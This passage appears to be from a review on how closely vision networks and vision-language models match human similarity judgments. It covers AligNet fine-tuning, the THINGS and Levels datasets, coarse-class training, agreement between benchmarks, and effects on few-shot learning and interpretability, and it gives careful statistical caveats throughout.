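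Relative gains like these can be misleading when the starting correlation is low. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the rank correlation rose by a factor of up to 14.47 for photographs that people had arranged on a screen. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the network with that gain must have started below 0.07.

The teacher model had learned from THINGS, so new human answers make a fairer test. The Levels dataset was collected for this purpose and contains people's answers to odd-one-out questions at three levels of abstraction. Random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy at each level.

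| Level | Images in a triplet | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coarse** | from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| **Fine** | from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| **Class boundary** | chosen to test where one category ends | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

After AligNet, DINOv2 scores best at the coarse level, DINOv1 at the fine level (both networks were originally trained without labels) and ViT-L, a classifier, at class boundaries. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that ViT-L's score rose by 0.62%, so its listed original score of 93.7%, which would imply a slight drop, is probably a misprint for 92.7%. DINOv1's fine-grained score stayed at 62.9%.

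The coarse level shows most clearly what training on class labels leaves out. ViT-B, a smaller classifier of the same type, scored 36.1% there, hardly better than guessing. Before AligNet, it placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them nearer to other animals.

Some scores exceed the agreement between people because they count matches with the majority's choice, while the last column measures how well individuals agreed.

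AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty about triplets more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues used response time as a sign of human uncertainty. At the coarse level, the rank correlation between response time and the networks' uncertainty was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and about 0.5 afterwards. For ambiguous images, this may matter as much as accuracy, since a network can choose the same odd one out as most people but with far too much confidence.

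### Changing the training task

Mehta and Bonner found that a network can match people well on THINGS without learning from any similarity judgments. They took a pretrained network's embeddings of all ImageNet training images and identified the directions along which the images varied most. Splitting the images at the median along the first three directions gave 2³ = 8 classes. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000.

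A simple AlexNet-style network trained on eight coarse classes derived from CLIP (a network trained on images and captions) matched the THINGS similarity matrix better than the same design trained on 1,000 classes. It also scored higher than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, although Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for significance. With coarse classes, 10,000 training images were enough to beat a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. Three newer designs also did better with coarse classes.

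The labels could have passed CLIP's own representation of the images on to the network. To check this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes also beat the 1,000-class network, though it scored slightly below the one trained on CLIP's classes.

THINGS probably favours the eight-class network, because most of its pairs combine objects from different broad groups. Mehta and Bonner also scored each object separately, and the eight-class network did better for 82% of them. But each score covers the object's similarity to all the others, most of which belong to other groups, so the test does not show whether the network ranks similarities among animals as people do. On a set of ambiguous cats and dogs, the 1,000-class network could well do better.

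Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks of one design on a mixture of two objectives, a discriminative one (learning which class an image belongs to) and a generative one (learning what images look like). A number $\alpha$ set the mixture, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). On all six of their tests of human-likeness, the best network was trained on a mixture of the two. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.6 for distorted image patches and about 0.8 for reproducing the spread of human votes in CIFAR-10H, which were not used in training.

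A mixture won all six tests, but nine of the 11 networks were mixtures, so this would happen about 30% of the time even if the scores were pure noise. Chance is a weaker explanation for why four of the six best values lie near 0.5 or 0.6. None of the tests measures how alike different objects are, so we don't know whether mixtures would also do well on THINGS or Levels.

### Models that answer in words

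A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text, can answer the similarity question directly, so the researcher does not have to choose a layer or a distance measure. However, the score then also depends on how well the model turns its representation of the images into an answer.

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of pairs of rocks from 1 to 9. They used 360 photographs of 30 types of rock, which form 64,620 pairs. When they averaged the ratings by rock type, the vision-language models agreed with people best, followed by CLIP's image embeddings and then ordinary classifiers. For individual pairs, every model's correlation with human ratings was modest, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

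GPT-4o gave mostly low ratings until Sanders and colleagues encouraged it in the prompt to use the middle of the scale. The ratings from the two prompts still correlated at 0.92 and produced nearly identical maps under a scaling method that uses only rank order, which is another reason to score such models by ranks.

Sanders and colleagues then used scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space and predicted how people in a separate experiment had sorted 120 of them into ten categories. Spaces built from the ratings of GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted the sorting better than one built from people's own similarity ratings. They suggest that the models capture a "denoised" form of human perception. But there were so few human ratings per pair that a model could represent human perception more accurately than the ratings do without matching it very closely, so the result is as much a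 reason for caution about sparse human data as a success for the models.

A larger comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones available only through their developers. On object triplets from THINGS, ten of the commercial models scored higher than CLIP, the best of 15 image encoders. But none of the seven small open vision-language models did better than guessing by position. These models contain their own image encoders, so some of the similarity structure is apparently lost before they answer. The confidence intervals of individual models overlap, so the results do not establish which model is best.

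These scores cannot be compared with the 67% ceiling for THINGS, because Athreya and Malladi counted agreement with the most common human choice instead of individual answers. They use 86.3% as the ceiling, which is how often people repeated their own answer to the same triplet, but a model could in principle exceed it by picking the most common choice every time.

On Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision networks, but did much worse than the networks fine-tuned with AligNet. Learning from language alone did not produce the structure that training on human judgments did.

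Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, introduced a format in which participants see two separate pairs of items and choose the pair that is more alike. This format suits rank correlation unusually well. They tested 12 embedding models and found only partial agreement with people. Just five of the models could process images, and those did best when all four items were images. The dataset is small, with 2,875 answers to 872 comparisons, or about three each, which leaves little data for estimating a ceiling.

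### Do the tests rank models alike?

Models that do well on one test of human-likeness do not reliably do well on others, which suggests that human-likeness is not a single property. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examined results from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and with people's classification behaviour. For the 80 models with complete results, the average correlation between tests was only 0.198.

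For 42 models, the comparison could also include the THINGS odd-one-out scores. These correlated more strongly with tests based on V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other tests of behaviour. That is surprising because the task is about what objects mean, and nobody has a good explanation for it. One test measured whether networks attend to the same parts of an image as people do, and its scores did not correlate significantly with those of any other test.

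The models' ranking also depends on how the tests are combined. When Ahlert and colleagues ranked the models by average rank instead of average score, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.47.

Encoder rankings on Athreya and Malladi's four tasks agreed somewhat better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. DINOv2 was the best encoder for judging which coloured marks belong together but was only average on THINGS triplets, where CLIP did best. CLIP was unremarkable on the colour task.

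Noise explains some of this disagreement. If two tests each rank the models with a reliability of 0.6, their rankings should correlate at no more than about 0.6, so a correlation of 0.62 could mean nearly complete agreement. Noise could explain a correlation of 0.15 only if the tests were very unreliable, so some of them must measure different properties.

Levels shows the same thing within a single task. Networks trained as classifiers scored at least 82% at class boundaries, close to the rate at which people agree with each other, but one of them scored near chance at the coarse level. A single average over the levels would hide this difference.

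### Matching objects without their names

Because broad groups can dominate a rank correlation, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a stricter test that removes the object names from both tables. A computer receives the human distances $D$ and the model's distances $D'$, and has to work out which object in one table corresponds to which object in the other. It looks for the matching that minimises

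$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the strength of the match between object $i$ in the human table and object $k$ in the model's. The sum is small if objects that are close together in one table match objects that are close together in the other. The score is the share of objects that the computer matches with themselves.

The earlier four-image example shows why this is harder. Swapping the clear cat and the doubtful animal gave a higher rank correlation than any other arrangement, including the correct one. A computer that matched the tables by rank correlation would therefore get only two of the four images right, although it would match every animal with an animal.

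For the THINGS objects, CLIP models did best, matching about 20% of objects correctly, compared with well under 1% for random matching. Networks trained on images without labels or captions matched individual objects no better than chance, but they matched objects with the right broad category more often than chance. Networks trained on class labels also did well at the category level.

A network may score low on this test even if it has fine structure. Two kinds of spoon may have almost the same distances to everything else, so a little noise in either table is enough to make the computer swap them. To interpret the 20%, we would also need to know how many objects the computer matches correctly between tables from two separate groups of people.

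The method also has trouble finding the best matching among so many possibilities. Takahashi and colleagues ran the search 500 times per comparison and reported both the matching with the smallest sum and the one with the most correct matches. Choosing the second requires knowing the correct matches, so they calculated a separate chance level for it that accounts for picking the best of 500 attempts.

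### Does a high score predict anything else?

The best evidence that human-like similarity is useful comes from AligNet, because the researchers changed the networks' similarities and then measured the effect. They tested the networks on several tasks unrelated to similarity judgments, both before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Result after AligNet |
|---|---|
| **Learning a class from one labelled example** | better in 32 of 40 cases |
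| **Recognising new subtypes of familiar classes (BREEDS)** | better for all models on all four datasets |
| **Photographs that networks tend to misclassify (ImageNet-A)** | better for all models, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

Some of the gains from one example were large. DINOv2's accuracy on photographs of pets, for instance, rose to 2.7 times its original value. But the fine-tuning did not help in eight of the 40 cases, so a closer match with people does not guarantee better learning from few examples.

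The students may also have benefited from other knowledge learned from their large teacher network, not just from the human judgments. Comparing them with students of the same teacher before its adjustment to THINGS would isolate the contribution of those judgments.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, summarise earlier findings that training networks on human similarity judgments helps them retrieve similar images but may make them worse at classification.

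These results do not show that, among networks not trained on human judgments, those with higher similarity scores will be more robust or learn faster. Showing that would require finding a correlation across existing models, which could have other causes, such as better training data.

Colin and colleagues looked for a similar correlation with interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what a network's internal features respond to. They showed participants images that strongly activated a feature, then asked them to click where the feature would appear in a new image or to describe it in words. The results cover six networks and 377 people.

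| Similarity test | Correlation with success at locating features |
|---|---|
| **THINGS** | 0.84 |
| **Levels, coarse** | 0.71 |
| **Levels, fine** | 0.20 |
| **NIGHTS (fine visual similarity)** | –0.41 |

The pattern makes sense, since people should find it easier to understand features that follow broad human categories, but six networks provide only weak evidence for it. The correlation with coarse Levels triplets is not significant. The correlation with THINGS has a p-value of 0.036, but it would not remain significant after correction for the nine network properties that Colin and colleagues tested. Another property, how narrowly a feature's activity is confined to one part of the image, predicted success better, at 0.91. Networks with more human-like broad categories may also have more localised features, and six networks are too few to separate the effects of the two properties.

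A model can be more accurate than people without making human-like errors. Athreya and Malladi had their 45 models identify objects from silhouettes, and 34 of them were more accurate than people. Only four of those 34 matched people in which images they got wrong as closely as people match each other.
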